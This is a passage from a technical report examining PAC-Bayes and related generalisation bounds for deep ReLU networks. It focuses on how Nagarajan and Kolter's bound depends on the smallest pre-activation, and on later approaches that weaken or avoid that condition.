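Let L_c cover all R + 1 sets from the start. Suppose the trained network violates some weak condition at an unseen example, and let set r be the first set with a property that is not positive. All properties in the earlier sets are positive at this example, so the ordering rule applies to each of the sets 1 to r. In all but a fraction 1/√m of draws, noise therefore changes each property in these sets by at most Δ/2. The property in set r that was not positive is then at most Δ/2 in the noisy copy. One property this low is enough to make the copy's L_½ equal to 1, whatever noise does to the later sets.

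This reproduces the first inequality in the proof of the theorem, but without μ_test. The training step works as before, with μ_train equal to zero, and a single use of PAC-Bayes gives

test error ≤ margin loss at γ + 2√((2KL + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1)) + 2/√m.

The number of sets, R, now affects the bound only through the ordering rule, where a larger R slightly lowers the permitted σ. In the linear example, the bound falls from 0.65 to about 0.22. Nagarajan and Kolter's published bounds keep the factor R, so for deep networks they are larger than they need to be under the same assumptions.

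The shorter proof also allows some training examples to violate the conditions. Each of these can count as an error, like an example with a small margin, so if 1% of the training examples violate a condition, the bound rises by at most 0.01. This helps when violations are rare, but not when nearly every training example violates some condition.

### Choosing σ and the thresholds before seeing the data

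So far the thresholds have been fixed numbers, as the proof requires. They define the loss L_½, and the PAC-Bayes inequality holds with probability 1 − δ for a loss chosen in advance. The noise level σ must also be fixed in advance because it is part of the prior, and it depends on the thresholds through the ordering rule.

Nobody knows before training how large the hidden norms will be. But the proof does not apply if the threshold is set after training, just above the largest hidden norm on the training set. The condition then holds on every training example by construction, for any network and any training set, so checking it there is not a test it could fail.

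Nagarajan and Kolter mention a way round this that uses more data: train the network on roughly 1/δ independent training sets and choose thresholds that hold across all the runs. With δ = 0.05 that means about 20 training sets, which anyone who had them would probably prefer to combine into one. The resulting bound covers only networks that stay within the thresholds, and it relies on training to produce such networks nearly every time.

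Their preferred solution is a grid of candidate values for each limit (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), chosen before seeing the data. Each combination of values has its own σ and its own version of the bound. As with the earlier candidate values for σ, they divide δ among the combinations so that all the versions hold simultaneously, by the union bound. After training, they pick the combination that fits the network best. If the largest hidden norm on the training set is 5, they use the limit 8, and the proof then gives a hidden norm below 16 on most unseen inputs. Rounding up loosens each limit by at most a factor of 2, which reduces σ by a constant factor.

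The grid can be finite because extreme values give no useful guarantee. If a hidden norm is so large that the required σ makes the bound exceed 1, the grid can omit it without losing anything. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the remaining range for each limit is at most polynomial in the width, depth, number of examples and margin threshold, so the number of doublings is only logarithmic in these quantities.

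With k limits and n candidate values for each, there are n^k combinations, and the term ln(2m/δ) grows by k ln n. In the linear example, three limits with 20 candidates each give 8,000 combinations, which add 9 to a numerator of about 640 and raise the bound by less than 0.002.

A deep ReLU network needs many more limits, because each layer and each pair of layers has its own. Nagarajan and Kolter count up to 4D² for depth D and note that the resulting term, of order D/√m apart from logarithms, doesn't affect the bound asymptotically. It can still be substantial at realistic sizes. With ten layers, 400 limits and 20 candidates for each limit, the addition is about 1,200. For 60,000 training examples, that alone contributes 0.28 to the bound, even if training has not moved the weights, and the induction would multiply this by R + 1.

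## What does the argument give for ReLU networks, and how large is the bound?

To apply the argument to ReLU networks, Nagarajan and Kolter have to choose properties that control the effect of noise and arrange them to satisfy the ordering rule. Their bound contains no product of spectral norms. In their experiments it grew more slowly with depth than earlier bounds, but it was extremely large.

### The properties and their order

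The frozen-pattern formula gives the effect of noise in terms of Jacobian rows and layer outputs, and it holds only if no unit flips. This suggests four kinds of property for each layer d. The theorem uses the worst value of each over the training inputs:

- a_d is the largest norm of the layer's output, and a_0 is the largest input norm.
- κ_d is the smallest absolute value of any pre-activation in the layer.
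- ζ_{d,e} is the length of the longest row of the Jacobian from an earlier layer e to layer d.
- ψ_{d,e} is the largest spectral norm of that Jacobian.

The norms should be small and the pre-activations far from zero. (The theorem replaces any norm below 1 with 1.) For most unseen inputs, the proof then guarantees that the norms are at most twice as large and the pre-activations at least half as far from zero.

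The proof works upwards through the network. At each layer it deals first with the spectral norms of the Jacobians, then their row lengths, then the norm of the layer's output, and finally the pre-activations. This order follows the way noise spreads. The Jacobian from layer e to layer d depends on the weights between them and on which units are on in layers e to d − 1. If the noise has flipped none of those units, it changes the Jacobian only through the weights. The Jacobian rows then limit how much noise reaches layer d. Once the proof has shown that no unit in layer d flips, it can move on to layer d + 1. At the output layer, it uses the margin instead of the pre-activations.

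The spectral norms keep the number of steps small. Noise in a layer c between e and d changes the Jacobian from e to d by a product of three matrices: the Jacobian from c to d, the noise, and the Jacobian from e to c − 1. Row lengths into layer d therefore depend on other row lengths into the same layer. If each needed its own place in the order, there would be about D² sets of properties. Nagarajan and Kolter instead bound the row lengths from c to d by the longest row of W_d times the spectral norm of the Jacobian from c to d − 1. That norm belongs to a lower layer, so all the row lengths into layer d can share one set, and the total is at most 4D sets.

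### Why small disturbances rule out flips

Suppose that every pre-activation in a layer is at least 0.02 from zero on the training inputs. The weaker condition for unseen inputs is then a distance of at least 0.01. The threshold Δ is the difference, 0.01, and the ordering rule allows noise to change the pre-activation by at most half of Δ, or 0.005. A pre-activation that starts at least 0.01 from zero cannot change sign when it moves by at most 0.005, so the unit does not flip.

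In general, noise must not move a pre-activation in layer d by more than κ_d/4, so σ has to be small enough for the unit whose pre-activation comes closest to zero across all training inputs, even if that unit hardly affects the output.

### The theorem and its five terms

Let w be the trained weights, z the initial weights and H the width of the network. Theorem 4.1 of Nagarajan and Kolter states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

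test error ≤ margin loss on the training set at γ + Õ(D‖w − z‖/(σ√m)).

The factor D comes from carrying the conditions over one set at a time. σ is the largest noise level that the ordering rule allows. Apart from constants and a logarithmic factor, 1/σ is √H times the largest of five terms.

Three of the terms contain the sum

N_d = ζ_{d,1}a_0 + ζ_{d,2}a_1 + … + ζ_{d,d}a_{d−1}.

The frozen-pattern formula implies that noise in layer e reaches a unit in layer d with a standard deviation of at most σζ_{d,e}a_{e−1}. Summing over the layers bounds the total noise at any one unit by σN_d, again up to a logarithmic factor. The table lists the five terms, each a maximum over the layers.

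| Term | Formula | What the noise must not disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Layer norm | N_d/a_d | the norm of a layer's output |
| Pre-activation | N_d/(√H κ_d) | the pre-activation closest to zero |
| Output | N_D/(√H γ) | the margin |
| Jacobian row | (ζ_{d−1,e} + ‖w_d‖ Σ ψ_{d−1,c} ζ_{c−1,e})/ζ_{d,e} | the row lengths of a Jacobian |
| Jacobian spectral | (ψ_{d−1,e} + ‖W_d‖ Σ ψ_{d−1,c} ψ_{c−1,e})/ψ_{d,e} | the spectral norm of a Jacobian |

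Here ‖w_d‖ is the length of the longest row of W_d, ‖W_d‖ is its spectral norm, and the sums run over the layers c strictly between e and d.

The layer-norm term compares the noise in a whole layer with the layer's output. Each of the H units receives noise of about σN_d, so the layer's noise vector has length about √H σN_d. This length must stay below half of a_d, so 1/σ must be at least about √H N_d/a_d. The pre-activation and output terms each concern a single unit or score, so the √H in their denominators cancels the √H in front.

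The two Jacobian terms measure how much noise changes the Jacobians. In each numerator, the first part comes from noise in W_d and the sum comes from noise in the layers between e and d. Noise in layer e or below does not change the Jacobian from e to d if no unit flips.

Only one layer's spectral norm appears at a time, never a product of several.

The pre-activation term is likely to dominate the bound, as the small network from the first section illustrates. Its input has norm 1, its pre-activations are 1.0 and −0.02, and its margin is 0.6. N_1 is 1 for the hidden layer and N_2 is 2 for the scores. With a margin threshold of 0.5, each score may change by 0.125, so the output condition allows σ up to about 0.06, ignoring the logarithm. The pre-activation of −0.02 may change by only 0.005, which limits σ to 0.005. The second unit therefore makes the bound about 12 times larger, even though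 it is off and contributes nothing to the scores.

The grid of candidate limits contains values that fit any network unless a pre-activation is exactly zero, so the theorem applies without first testing the network. The assumption that pre-activations are not too small therefore affects the size of the bound. If κ_d is tiny, σ is also tiny and the bound is huge.

### How the bound grows with depth

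Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks of width 40 and various depths on 4,096 MNIST digits. They used stochastic gradient descent and stopped training each network when it classified at least 99% of the digits correctly with a margin of at least 10. The margin loss at γ = 10 is then at most 0.01, so nearly all of the bound comes from the complexity term.

Four of the five terms, all except the pre-activation term, typically lay between 1 and 100 and grew with depth D roughly as 1.57^D. The corresponding quantity in the spectral-norm bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro is the product of the spectral norms, the depth and the largest input norm, divided by γ. It reached between 1,000 and 100,000 and grew as 2.15^D. The two complete bounds grew at these same rates, respectively.

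Over 20 extra layers, 1.57^D grows by a factor of about 8,000 and 2.15^D by a factor of about 4.5 million, though both grow exponentially. In a table of existing bounds in his thesis, Nagarajan lists this bound as polynomial in depth, but elsewhere in the same chapter he counts it among those that grow exponentially. The two descriptions are compatible because the formula depends explicitly on depth only through a factor of D and sums over layers, while the norms that go into it grew exponentially with depth in the trained networks.

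Although the new bound grows more slowly with depth, at the depths in the main experiment it was orders of magnitude larger than both the bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro and the related one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. At a depth of 28, where Nagarajan and Kolter report 12 training runs, it was smaller than both, as expected from the growth rates. However, these runs were not part of the same series. The original training method was unstable at this depth, so they switched to another optimiser, Adam, and stopped at 95% training accuracy.

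The plots leave out each bound's dependence on the number of training examples, m, and a factor of log(DH), so the plotted numbers are not the values of the bounds. Restoring the factor 1/√m alone would divide every value by 64. The plots can be used to compare growth rates, but not to tell whether any bound is below 1. To make the comparison fair, Nagarajan and Kolter changed the two older bounds to use the distance from the initial weights instead of the distance from the origin.

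They also varied the width, at depths of 8 and 14, using a version of the bound that avoids the spectral norms of the Jacobians. Calculating those norms takes a lot of computation because there are about D² Jacobians for every training example. The version without them needs about D² sets of properties and is looser by a factor of D. The Jacobian row term did not change with width, the layer-norm term fell slightly, and the output term fell as 1/√H. The theorem multiplies the largest term by √H, so the bound can grow with width even if none of the terms does.

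### Why the smallest pre-activation is so close to zero

The pre-activation term makes the bound much larger than the other four terms would. It depends on the smallest absolute pre-activation across all hidden units and training inputs. A network of depth 8 and width 40 has seven hidden layers, so 4,096 training examples produce 7 × 40 × 4,096, or about 1.1 million, pre-activations.

If these values followed a standard normal distribution, the probability that a single value lies within a small distance t of zero would be about 0.8t. Among 1.1 million values, the smallest absolute value would typically be about 10⁻⁶. Any smooth distribution that gives some weight to values near zero has the same effect, even when training goes well.

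At width 1,280, the computer rounded the smallest pre-activation to zero, which makes the pre-activation term undefined, so the theorem gives no bound. Ten hidden layers of this width have about 52 million pre-activations, and under the same normal distribution the smallest would be around 2 × 10⁻⁸. Standard single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits, so a sum of ordinary-sized numbers that nearly cancel can easily come out as exactly zero.

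More training data makes the problem worse. In the normal model, the smallest value shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so the pre-activation term grows in proportion to m. The bound divides this term by only √m, so it would grow as √m even if the weights moved no further.

Nagarajan and Kolter describe the best case, in which a layer spreads its total signal evenly over its units. If the norm of the pre-activation vector does not depend on the width H, each pre-activation has a size of about 1/√H. The pre-activation term would then not grow with width, but no unit in the layer could be near zero on any input.

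### Ignoring the smallest pre-activations

Nagarajan and Kolter computed two variants of the term to see how large it would be with more typical pre-activations. One ignores the 5% of training examples with the smallest pre-activations. The other, the median variant, keeps every example but ignores the half of the units in each layer with the smallest pre-activations for each input. At width 40, the 5% variant was around 10,000 and the median variant around 100. The actual term was orders of magnitude larger than either.

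The normal model also implies that the median variant is the smaller of the two. Each example has 280 pre-activations at depth 8. Dropping the worst 5% of examples would raise the smallest remaining value from about 10⁻⁶ to about 2 × 10⁻⁴. Dropping half of the units would raise it to about 0.3, because a smaller value could remain only if more than half of a layer's 40 units were within 0.3 of zero on the same input, and on average fewer than a quarter are.

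Replacing the actual term with either variant made the bound orders of magnitude smaller. At larger depths, the 5% variant gave a lower value than the existing bounds. But Nagarajan and Kolter point out that neither variant gives a valid bound.

The 5% variant fails because the theorem assumes that every training example meets every condition. If 5% of them violate a condition, the proof has to add that 0.05 again at each later step. At depth 8, if the violations were all in the first layer, this would add 0.05 at each of 28 steps, or 1.4 in total. The network may also fail to be resilient on those same examples, which could add nearly as much again. The shorter proof in the previous section adds the 0.05 only once, so it could make the 5% variant a valid bound.

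The median variant has a more serious problem. It ignores half of the units on every input, so no training example meets the conditions for all units. Noise of the size it allows would flip many of the ignored units, so the frozen-pattern formula would no longer hold.

### What the constants imply

Nagarajan and Kolter do not state the constants in their theorem or calculate a complete value for the bound. Their proof does determine the constants, and the figures below are this report's own calculations from it.

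A network of depth 8 has at most 32 sets of properties plus the margin, so the induction takes up to 33 steps. Each step adds the ε from the previous section, which is a square-root term plus 2/√m.

With 60,000 training examples, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of zero (as if training had not moved the weights), each step adds about 0.043 to the bound, of which the square-root part is more than 0.03. The total after 33 steps is about 1.4, so the bound is vacuous even without any contribution from the distance the weights moved, the Jacobians or the pre-activations.

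The figure of 32 sets is slightly too high, because the first layer has no Jacobian from an earlier layer and the output layer needs no conditions on its norm or its pre-activations. An exact count gives 29 sets and so 30 steps, which together still add about 1.3 to the bound. There are 71 separate limits at this depth, and a grid of 20 candidate values for each would raise the addition to about 0.13 per step, or 4 in total.

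At a depth of 28, where the bound is tighter than the older bounds, the exact number of steps is 110. With the experiments' 4,096 examples and again a KL of zero, these steps add about 17 to the bound even without the grid. The advantage at this depth is therefore evidence about how the bounds grow with depth, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the network.

The shorter proof uses the PAC-Bayes inequality only once, so it avoids the repeated penalty. The bound depends mainly on 2‖w − z‖/(σ√m), which is below 1 only if the weights have moved less than σ√m/2. The next table shows how little movement this allows for a network of depth 8 and width 40 with 4,096 training examples. The first two rows use pre-activations from the normal model and set N_d to 1, its lowest possible value. The last row drops the pre-activation condition and assumes that the largest remaining term is 10, which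 is in the middle of the measured range on a logarithmic scale.

| What limits the noise | 1/σ is at least about | Weights may move at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest pre-activation, 10⁻⁶ | 20,000,000 | 0.0000016 |
| Smallest after dropping 5% of examples, 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 | 0.0003 |
| No pre-activation condition, largest other term 10 | 670 | 0.05 |

These limits are generous because they leave out the grid and the extra room the proof needs for the weaker conditions on unseen inputs. The initial weight matrices have a Frobenius norm of about √H each, or roughly 18 for all eight layers together. Even in the last row, the weights could move by only about 0.3% of that combined norm before the bound became vacuous.

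Nagarajan and Kolter call the dependence on the smallest pre-activation the only bottleneck in their bound. This is reasonable as a comparison with the spectral-norm bounds, since without that dependence their bound could be smaller than those at a depth as low as 8. However, removing the dependence would not bring the bound below 1. In his thesis, Nagarajan lists this bound among those that are not numerically small for realistic dataset sizes.

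## Can the condition on small pre-activations be weakened or avoided?

Nagarajan and Kolter need every pre-activation to stay away from zero because their proof rules out all flips. A flip makes the Jacobians jump, although the output changes continuously. When a unit turns on, its outgoing weights enter the Jacobian at full strength, however small its pre-activation is. In the small network from the first section, turning on the second unit changes the Jacobian row for the first score from (1, 0) to (1, 2), while the score barely moves. A proof that controls noise through Jacobians therefore has to exclude flips or make the Jacobians change gradually, but other proofs avoid Jacobians altogether.

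### Smoothing the activation function

The Jacobian jumps because ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. In *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, Wei and Ma (2020) mainly study activation functions whose slope changes gradually. One such function is ln(1 + e^(ka))/k for a pre-activation a. With k = 100, it stays within 0.007 of ReLU, and its slope changes at a rate of at most k/4 = 25.

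Their bound uses much the same measurements as Nagarajan and Kolter's, namely the norms of the hidden layers and the spectral norms of the Jacobians between layers, both on the training inputs. Each quantity has a limit and an indicator, which equals 1 up to the limit and then falls in a straight line to 0 at twice the limit. The augmented loss is

1 − (1 − original loss) × (product of all the indicators).

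Suppose the limit on a layer's norm is 10 and the network classifies an input correctly, so the original loss is 0. If all other limits hold, the augmented loss is 0 at a norm of 8, 0.5 at a norm of 15, and 1 at a norm of 20 or more. The augmented loss is never below the original, so a bound on its test average also bounds the test error. There is no need to prove separately that the conditions hold on unseen inputs, because the augmented loss already counts any serious violation as an error.

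Wei and Ma bound the augmented loss using covering numbers instead of PAC-Bayes. A cover of a class of functions is a finite list such that every function in the class lies within a distance ε of one on the list, and the covering number is the length of the shortest such list. Its logarithm plays the role of KL in PAC-Bayes. One covers a class of networks by rounding each layer to an entry on a list for that layer. The rounding error passes through the later layers much as noise does, and in the worst case it is multiplied by the product of their spectral norms.

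The augmented loss limits this growth because it is constant wherever the Jacobians are large. But the indicators depend on the hidden layers, so a small rounding error might change them a lot. Wei and Ma's first attempt, which limited only the layer norms and the derivatives of the loss, ran into this problem. They solved it by adding an indicator for the Jacobian between every pair of layers. The change in any Jacobian is a sum over the layers it spans. Each term is the product of the Jacobian above a layer, the change in the activation function's slopes at that layer, and the Jacobian below it. The other indicators limit the two Jacobians, and the smoothness of the activation function limits the change in slopes.

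The resulting bound covers the trained network itself and contains no term for small pre-activations. In simplified form, its main part is proportional to

(J/γ + D³J²)aS/√m,

where J is the largest Jacobian norm, a is the largest norm of any input or hidden layer, γ is the smallest training margin, and S grows with the size of the weights. J, a and S are all at least 1. The bound is polynomial in the depth D as long as J and a do not themselves grow exponentially. It is still large, since D³/√m is already about 4 for ten layers and 60,000 examples. The simplified form exaggerates the cost, but the full theorem contains a triple sum over layers. For the first of ten layers, this sum comes to 660 even if every Jacobian norm is 1 and the slope changes at a rate of at most 1.

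The same paper has a version for ReLU, which again depends on the smallest pre-activation. It adds an indicator that falls to 0 when any pre-activation comes too close to zero. Wherever the loss still varies, no unit is close to switching on or off, so the slopes do not change and the triple sum disappears. But the extra indicator has to fall from 1 to 0 within half the smallest training pre-activation. If that pre-activation is 10⁻⁶, as in the normal model of the previous section, the indicator changes at a rate of 2 million.

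The training loss is an average, so this method could also set a higher limit and count the training examples that violate it as errors. Counting the worst 5% as errors would raise the limit to about 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the normal model and lower the rate to 10,000, which is a large improvement but still a heavy penalty.

Wei and Ma trained WideResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers, on CIFAR-10. In networks of 10 to 28 layers, the leading term of their bound was much smaller than the product of spectral norms and grew more slowly with depth. The theorem needs a modification to cover the shortcuts. Penalising large Jacobians during training also lowered the test error, for example from 10.44% to 8.25% without the usual data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. This supports the choice of Jacobians as the quantity to control, but gives little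 information about the size of the bound.

### A margin that covers every layer

In a follow-up, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, replace the long list of conditions with a single quantity. The ordinary margin concerns only the output scores, whereas their all-layer margin allows small changes in every layer at once. Write the network as a chain of functions f_1, …, f_k, and add a vector to the output of each:

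h_i = f_i(h_{i−1}) + δ_i‖h_{i−1}‖, with h_0 = x.

Suppose we perturb each layer i by δ_i multiplied by the norm of the layer below, which makes the perturbations comparable across layers. The all-layer margin M(x, y) is the smallest value of √(‖δ_1‖² + … + ‖δ_k‖²) that makes the network misclassify the input. It is zero if the network already misclassifies the input without any perturbation.

In the small network, with changes allowed only after the two weight matrices, the smallest change that causes an error alters the output scores directly. The first score is 0.6 higher than the second, so lowering the first and raising the second by 0.3 each is enough. Because the hidden layer has norm 1, this takes a δ of length 0.3√2, and the all-layer margin is about 0.42. The margin would be the same if the second unit's pre-activation were −0.0002 instead of −0.02. In Nagarajan and Kolter's bound,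 that pre-activation limits the noise more than anything else.

The proof becomes short because the all-layer margin cannot change quickly when the weights change. Take two networks F and G with layers f_i and g_i, and the smallest set of changes that makes F misclassify an input. Now apply those changes to G, and at each layer also add the difference between f_i and g_i at the current hidden values. G then passes through exactly the same hidden values as F and makes the same mistake. The extra change at layer i is at most ‖f_i − g_i‖, the largest factor by which the difference between the layers can stretch a vector, so

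|M_F(x, y) − M_G(x, y)| ≤ √(‖f_1 − g_1‖² + … + ‖f_k − g_k‖²).

This holds at every input, seen or unseen, and the proof does not use activation patterns or Jacobians. For a weight layer, ‖f_i − g_i‖ is the spectral norm of the difference between the two matrices. The activation function contributes nothing because it is the same in both networks.

The inequality would also simplify Nagarajan and Kolter's argument. If the all-layer margin were the only property, resilience on unseen inputs would follow from the size of the noise matrices, and no conditions would have to carry over. For ten layers of width 1,000 and σ = 0.001, each noise matrix has a spectral norm of about 0.06, so the all-layer margin changes by at most about 0.2. However, this noise is too small for a useful bound, because the KL divergence is 12.5 million if training has moved the weights a distance of 5.

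Wei and Ma use covering numbers here as well. For a network that fits the training set perfectly, they show that

test error ≲ (C_1 + … + C_k) × √(average of 1/M²) × (ln m)²/√m,

plus a small term, where C_i measures the complexity of layer i and the average is over the training examples. One difficult example therefore does less damage than in a bound that uses the worst value. The size is again a problem. With 60,000 examples, the last factor is about 0.5. A layer of width 1,000 whose weights have moved a distance of 1 has a complexity of at least about 32, unless the movement is concentrated in a few weights.

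For smooth activation functions, Wei and Ma prove a lower limit on M in terms of the Jacobians, layer norms and ordinary margin at the same training example. Nagarajan and Kolter instead combine the worst Jacobian, the worst norm and the worst margin, which may come from three different examples. For ReLU, Wei and Ma's bound uses M directly, which removes the smallest pre-activation. But M is hard to compute, because finding the smallest harmful change means searching over all layers at once. The spectral norms give a safe lower limit on M, but using it brings their product back into the bound.

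An approximate search is good enough for training. Wei and Ma took one gradient step towards a harmful change in the hidden layers and then updated the weights to lower the loss under that change. On CIFAR-10, the validation error of a 16-layer WideResNet fell from 4.15% to 3.42%, and from 9.43% to 6.72% when 20% of the training labels were random. These are the best values from single runs. The search cannot certify the bound, because finding a harmful change shows only that the margin is no larger than that change, while the bound requires proof that no smaller harmful change exists.

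### Treating the network as linear for each input

Banerjee, Chen and Zhou (2020), in *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds*, return to Gaussian noise and PAC-Bayes, but they allow the noise to switch units on or off. As long as the activation pattern for an input stays fixed, the network acts as a linear one, so its scores depend smoothly on the weights and Gaussian noise rarely changes the scores much. Banerjee et al. use this to relate the noisy copies to the trained network.

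In a ReLU network, the noise also changes which units are active, and so which linear network applies. Banerjee and colleagues follow the random activation pattern up through the network, treating the layers as steps in a martingale difference sequence, where each random term averages zero given the ones before it. The sum of these terms is rarely far from zero, even though they depend on one another. Like Nagarajan and Kolter, they analyse one input at a time and then average over inputs.

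Apart from constants, their bound is

test error ≤ margin loss at (γ + 2ϱ) + (C + ‖w − z‖²/σ²)/(2m) + c_0 exp(−min(c_2γ², c_1γ)).

The extra margin 2ϱ compensates for the lack of smoothness. It depends on the norm of the weights, and the bound does not involve the smallest pre-activation. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the extra margin is not a serious obstacle, because scaling all the weights of a ReLU network of depth D by a factor c multiplies its margins by c^D. But scaling by a large factor also moves the weights further from their initial values, which increases another term in the bound.

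C measures curvature. Let H_j be the second derivative of the training loss with respect to weight j, with each input's activation pattern held fixed. Weight j contributes ln(σ²H_j) to C if σ²H_j is above 1, and nothing otherwise. This formula comes from giving each weight its own noise level, with less noise where the loss curves sharply. In the experiments, σ²H_j exceeded 1 for only a few weights.

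The choice of σ balances curvature against distance from the initial weights. Suppose 1,000 weights have a curvature of 10,000, the others are flat, and training has moved the weights a distance of 5. With σ = 0.1, C is about 4,600 and the distance term is 2,500. For 60,000 examples, together they add about 0.06. With σ = 0.01, C falls to zero, but the distance term rises to 250,000 and adds about 2.1. Weights that have moved far therefore need to be flat, but a weight that has hardly moved can be sharp without adding much, provided that the prior gives it a small noise level in advance.

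The bound showed the right trends, as it fell when the training set grew, unlike some spectral-norm bounds, and rose with the share of random labels even though the training error stayed at zero. Banerjee and colleagues did not try to make the bound numerically tight, and its value depends on the constants and on how the extra margin compares with the network's margins.

### Counting only the units that might be on

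A unit whose pre-activation is far below zero stays off under small noise, so its weights cannot affect the output. *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks* (Muthukumar and Sulam, 2023) requires a chosen number of such units in each layer and lets the others switch on or off. Pre-activations near zero are then harmless as long as each layer has enough units far below zero.

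The user picks a number s_d for each layer d. The layer's sparse radius at an input is how far the s_d-th most negative pre-activation lies below zero, divided by an upper bound on the size of any pre-activation in that layer. If noise changes each layer's weights by at most a fraction ε, in a suitable norm, then the s_d most negative units stay off whenever the radius is at least (1 + ε)^d − 1. The theorem requires a radius of at least three times this value on the training inputs, which leaves a margin for generalising to unseen inputs.

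The remaining units need no condition because ReLU never enlarges a difference between two pre-activations, even when a unit switches on or off. Muthukumar and Sulam can therefore apply the worst-case argument of the spectral-norm bounds to smaller matrices, without the rows and columns of the inactive units. The set of inactive units can differ between inputs, so they take the worst choice of rows and columns.

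They feed these conditions into Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem. For a network with K hidden layers, this gives

test error ≤ margin loss + 2K × (share of training inputs with too small a radius in some layer) + Õ(√(KL/m)).

The condition may fail on some training inputs, but these failures raise the bound considerably. If it fails on 1% of them in a network with five hidden layers, the bound rises by 0.1.

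More inactive units allow more noise. In layers of width 1,000, raising the number of stably inactive units from 0 to 900 allows a σ about three times as large and makes KL about ten times smaller. If no units are required to be stably inactive, the condition on the radius disappears and the bound becomes an improved version of the one by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro.

Muthukumar and Sulam write that their bound is not exponential in depth, but acknowledge that the margin threshold and the radius thresholds are. They are right about the bound, because the exponential quantities appear only inside losses that cannot exceed 1, but a margin loss of 1 already makes the bound vacuous. To keep the margin loss low, ε has to shrink as the product of the reduced norms grows, and KL is proportional to 1/ε². The product therefore affects the bound much as it does in the spectral-norm approach,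 with smaller factors. *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors* (2022), a precursor that studies changes to the input, reports that the reduced norms improve on the full product by a factor of 2 to 3 in typical settings.

The radius condition also becomes harder to meet with depth. With ε = 0.001, the tenth hidden layer needs a radius of about 0.03, which is the typical size of a pre-activation in the earlier example of a layer with 1,000 units. If the pre-activations are normally distributed, only about 160 of the units are that far below zero. The permitted σ is then about 2 × 10⁻⁶ for rows of length 1, and moving the weights a distance of 5 gives a KL of about 2 × 10¹². The method therefore needs much sparser or much shallower networks.

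Weakening or avoiding the condition can work for networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST, Muthukumar and Sulam obtained bounds below 1 for a network of width 100, with about 79,000 weights, trained on at most 55,000 images. They centred the prior on a network trained on 5% of the training data, left those examples out of the error terms, and used a penalty to keep the final weights close to the prior. This follows the rule that an explanation may use only the training set. But the bounds are small partly because training on the first 5% of the data had already placed the prior near a good network.

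### Bounds for a single random draw

All of these methods try to connect the noisy copies to one fixed network. A disintegrated PAC-Bayes bound avoids that step by covering a single random draw instead of the average over Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the training set and one network v drawn from Q,

m × kl(training error of v, test error of v) ≤ ln(q(v)/p(v)) + ln(2√m/δ),

where kl is the divergence between two coins from the tighter PAC-Bayes inequality. The logarithm of the density ratio at v takes the place of its average, KL.

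The proof resembles that of the PAC-Bayes inequality, but it applies Markov's inequality to the single draw. Let E(v) be the exponential of the left-hand side. E(v)p(v)/q(v) has an average of at most 2√m over training sets and draws from Q, so it exceeds 2√m/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives the bound. The proof does not use the network's response to noise on unseen inputs.

With Gaussian noise, using a single draw changes the bound only slightly. In the earlier example with a KL of 1,250, the logarithm for a single draw varies around that value with a standard deviation of 50. A user could draw the noise once, keep the resulting network and have a bound for it. That network has fixed weights, but they are not the weights that training returned.

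Clerico, Farghly and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes*, give a bound that applies to the returned network, with the random initial weights as the only source of noise. Let P be the distribution of the initial weights and Q the distribution of the weights after training. An ordinary training run then draws once from Q, even if every step after initialisation is deterministic.

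Evaluating the bound requires the density of Q at the final weights. Training is first treated as a continuous path. Where the loss curves upwards, gradient descent pulls nearby paths together and the density rises. The log density grows at a rate equal to the sum of the second derivatives of the training objective with respect to each weight. The bound therefore contains this sum, integrated along the whole path from the initial weights h_0 to the final weights h_T, plus ln(p(h_0)/p(h_T)), so it depends on how flat the loss is throughout training and not only at the end.

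For a quadratic loss, the curvature term in each direction equals the logarithm of the factor by which training has shrunk the distance to the minimum, so shrinking that distance a hundredfold adds 4.6. If this happens in as many directions as there are training examples, m, it adds 4.6m, and after division by m the bound on the error rate is at least 0.99. The bound is smaller when the final weights depend more on the starting point. Clerico and colleagues point out that as training continues, the final weights concentrate on the minima and the bound grows without limit. The user also has to fix the training time in advance or accept a logarithmic penalty for choosing it from a list.

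The theorem assumes smoothness rather than a condition on the smallest pre-activation. For ordinary gradient descent, the path must, with high probability, stay in a region where the training objective is twice differentiable and its gradient changes gradually. The gradient of a ReLU network can jump wherever a training input has a pre-activation of zero, so the region must exclude a band around each such point. Small pre-activations on training inputs can therefore still violate the smoothness assumption, though those on unseen inputs do not affect it.

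### Approaches from 2026

*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* chooses the covariance of the noise in each layer to minimise the KL divergence, subject to a limit on how much the scores may change, rather than giving every weight the same noise level. Weights that barely affect the scores can then receive more noise. Different assumptions about the sensitivity of the outputs, such as low rank or the repeated structure of a convolution, lead to different bounds, and several existing results are special cases.

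Its general theorem covers the trained network and contains no term for the smallest pre-activation, but it keeps the requirement of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro that half of all noise draws be harmless on every possible input at once. Any proof that the noise meets this requirement must account for the flips the noise causes. The first-order expansion described earlier ignores these flips, so shaping the noise better does not alone solve the problem.

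Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use algorithmic stability instead of noise in the weights. During training, their software tracks an interval for each weight that contains every value the weight could take if up to k training examples were replaced. It then passes these intervals through the network to bound the loss on each input.

Interval arithmetic handles flips without any special condition. If a pre-activation lies between −0.02 and 0.03, the output of the ReLU unit lies between 0 and 0.03, whether or not the unit is on. However, the intervals widen from layer to layer and from one training step to the next, because the calculation includes combinations of values that cannot occur together. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report that their bounds loosen with depth and can become vacuous.

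The main result bounds the average generalisation gap over training sets, not the gap of the one network the user has trained. It multiplies a certified sensitivity by a correction factor, which is about 3.9 at the default setting and δ = 0.05. The sensitivity must also allow for training sets that differ from the observed one in many examples. In the experiments, the bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other rigorous stability bounds, but with large models they certified only a classification head, the small final part that turns internal features into class scores.

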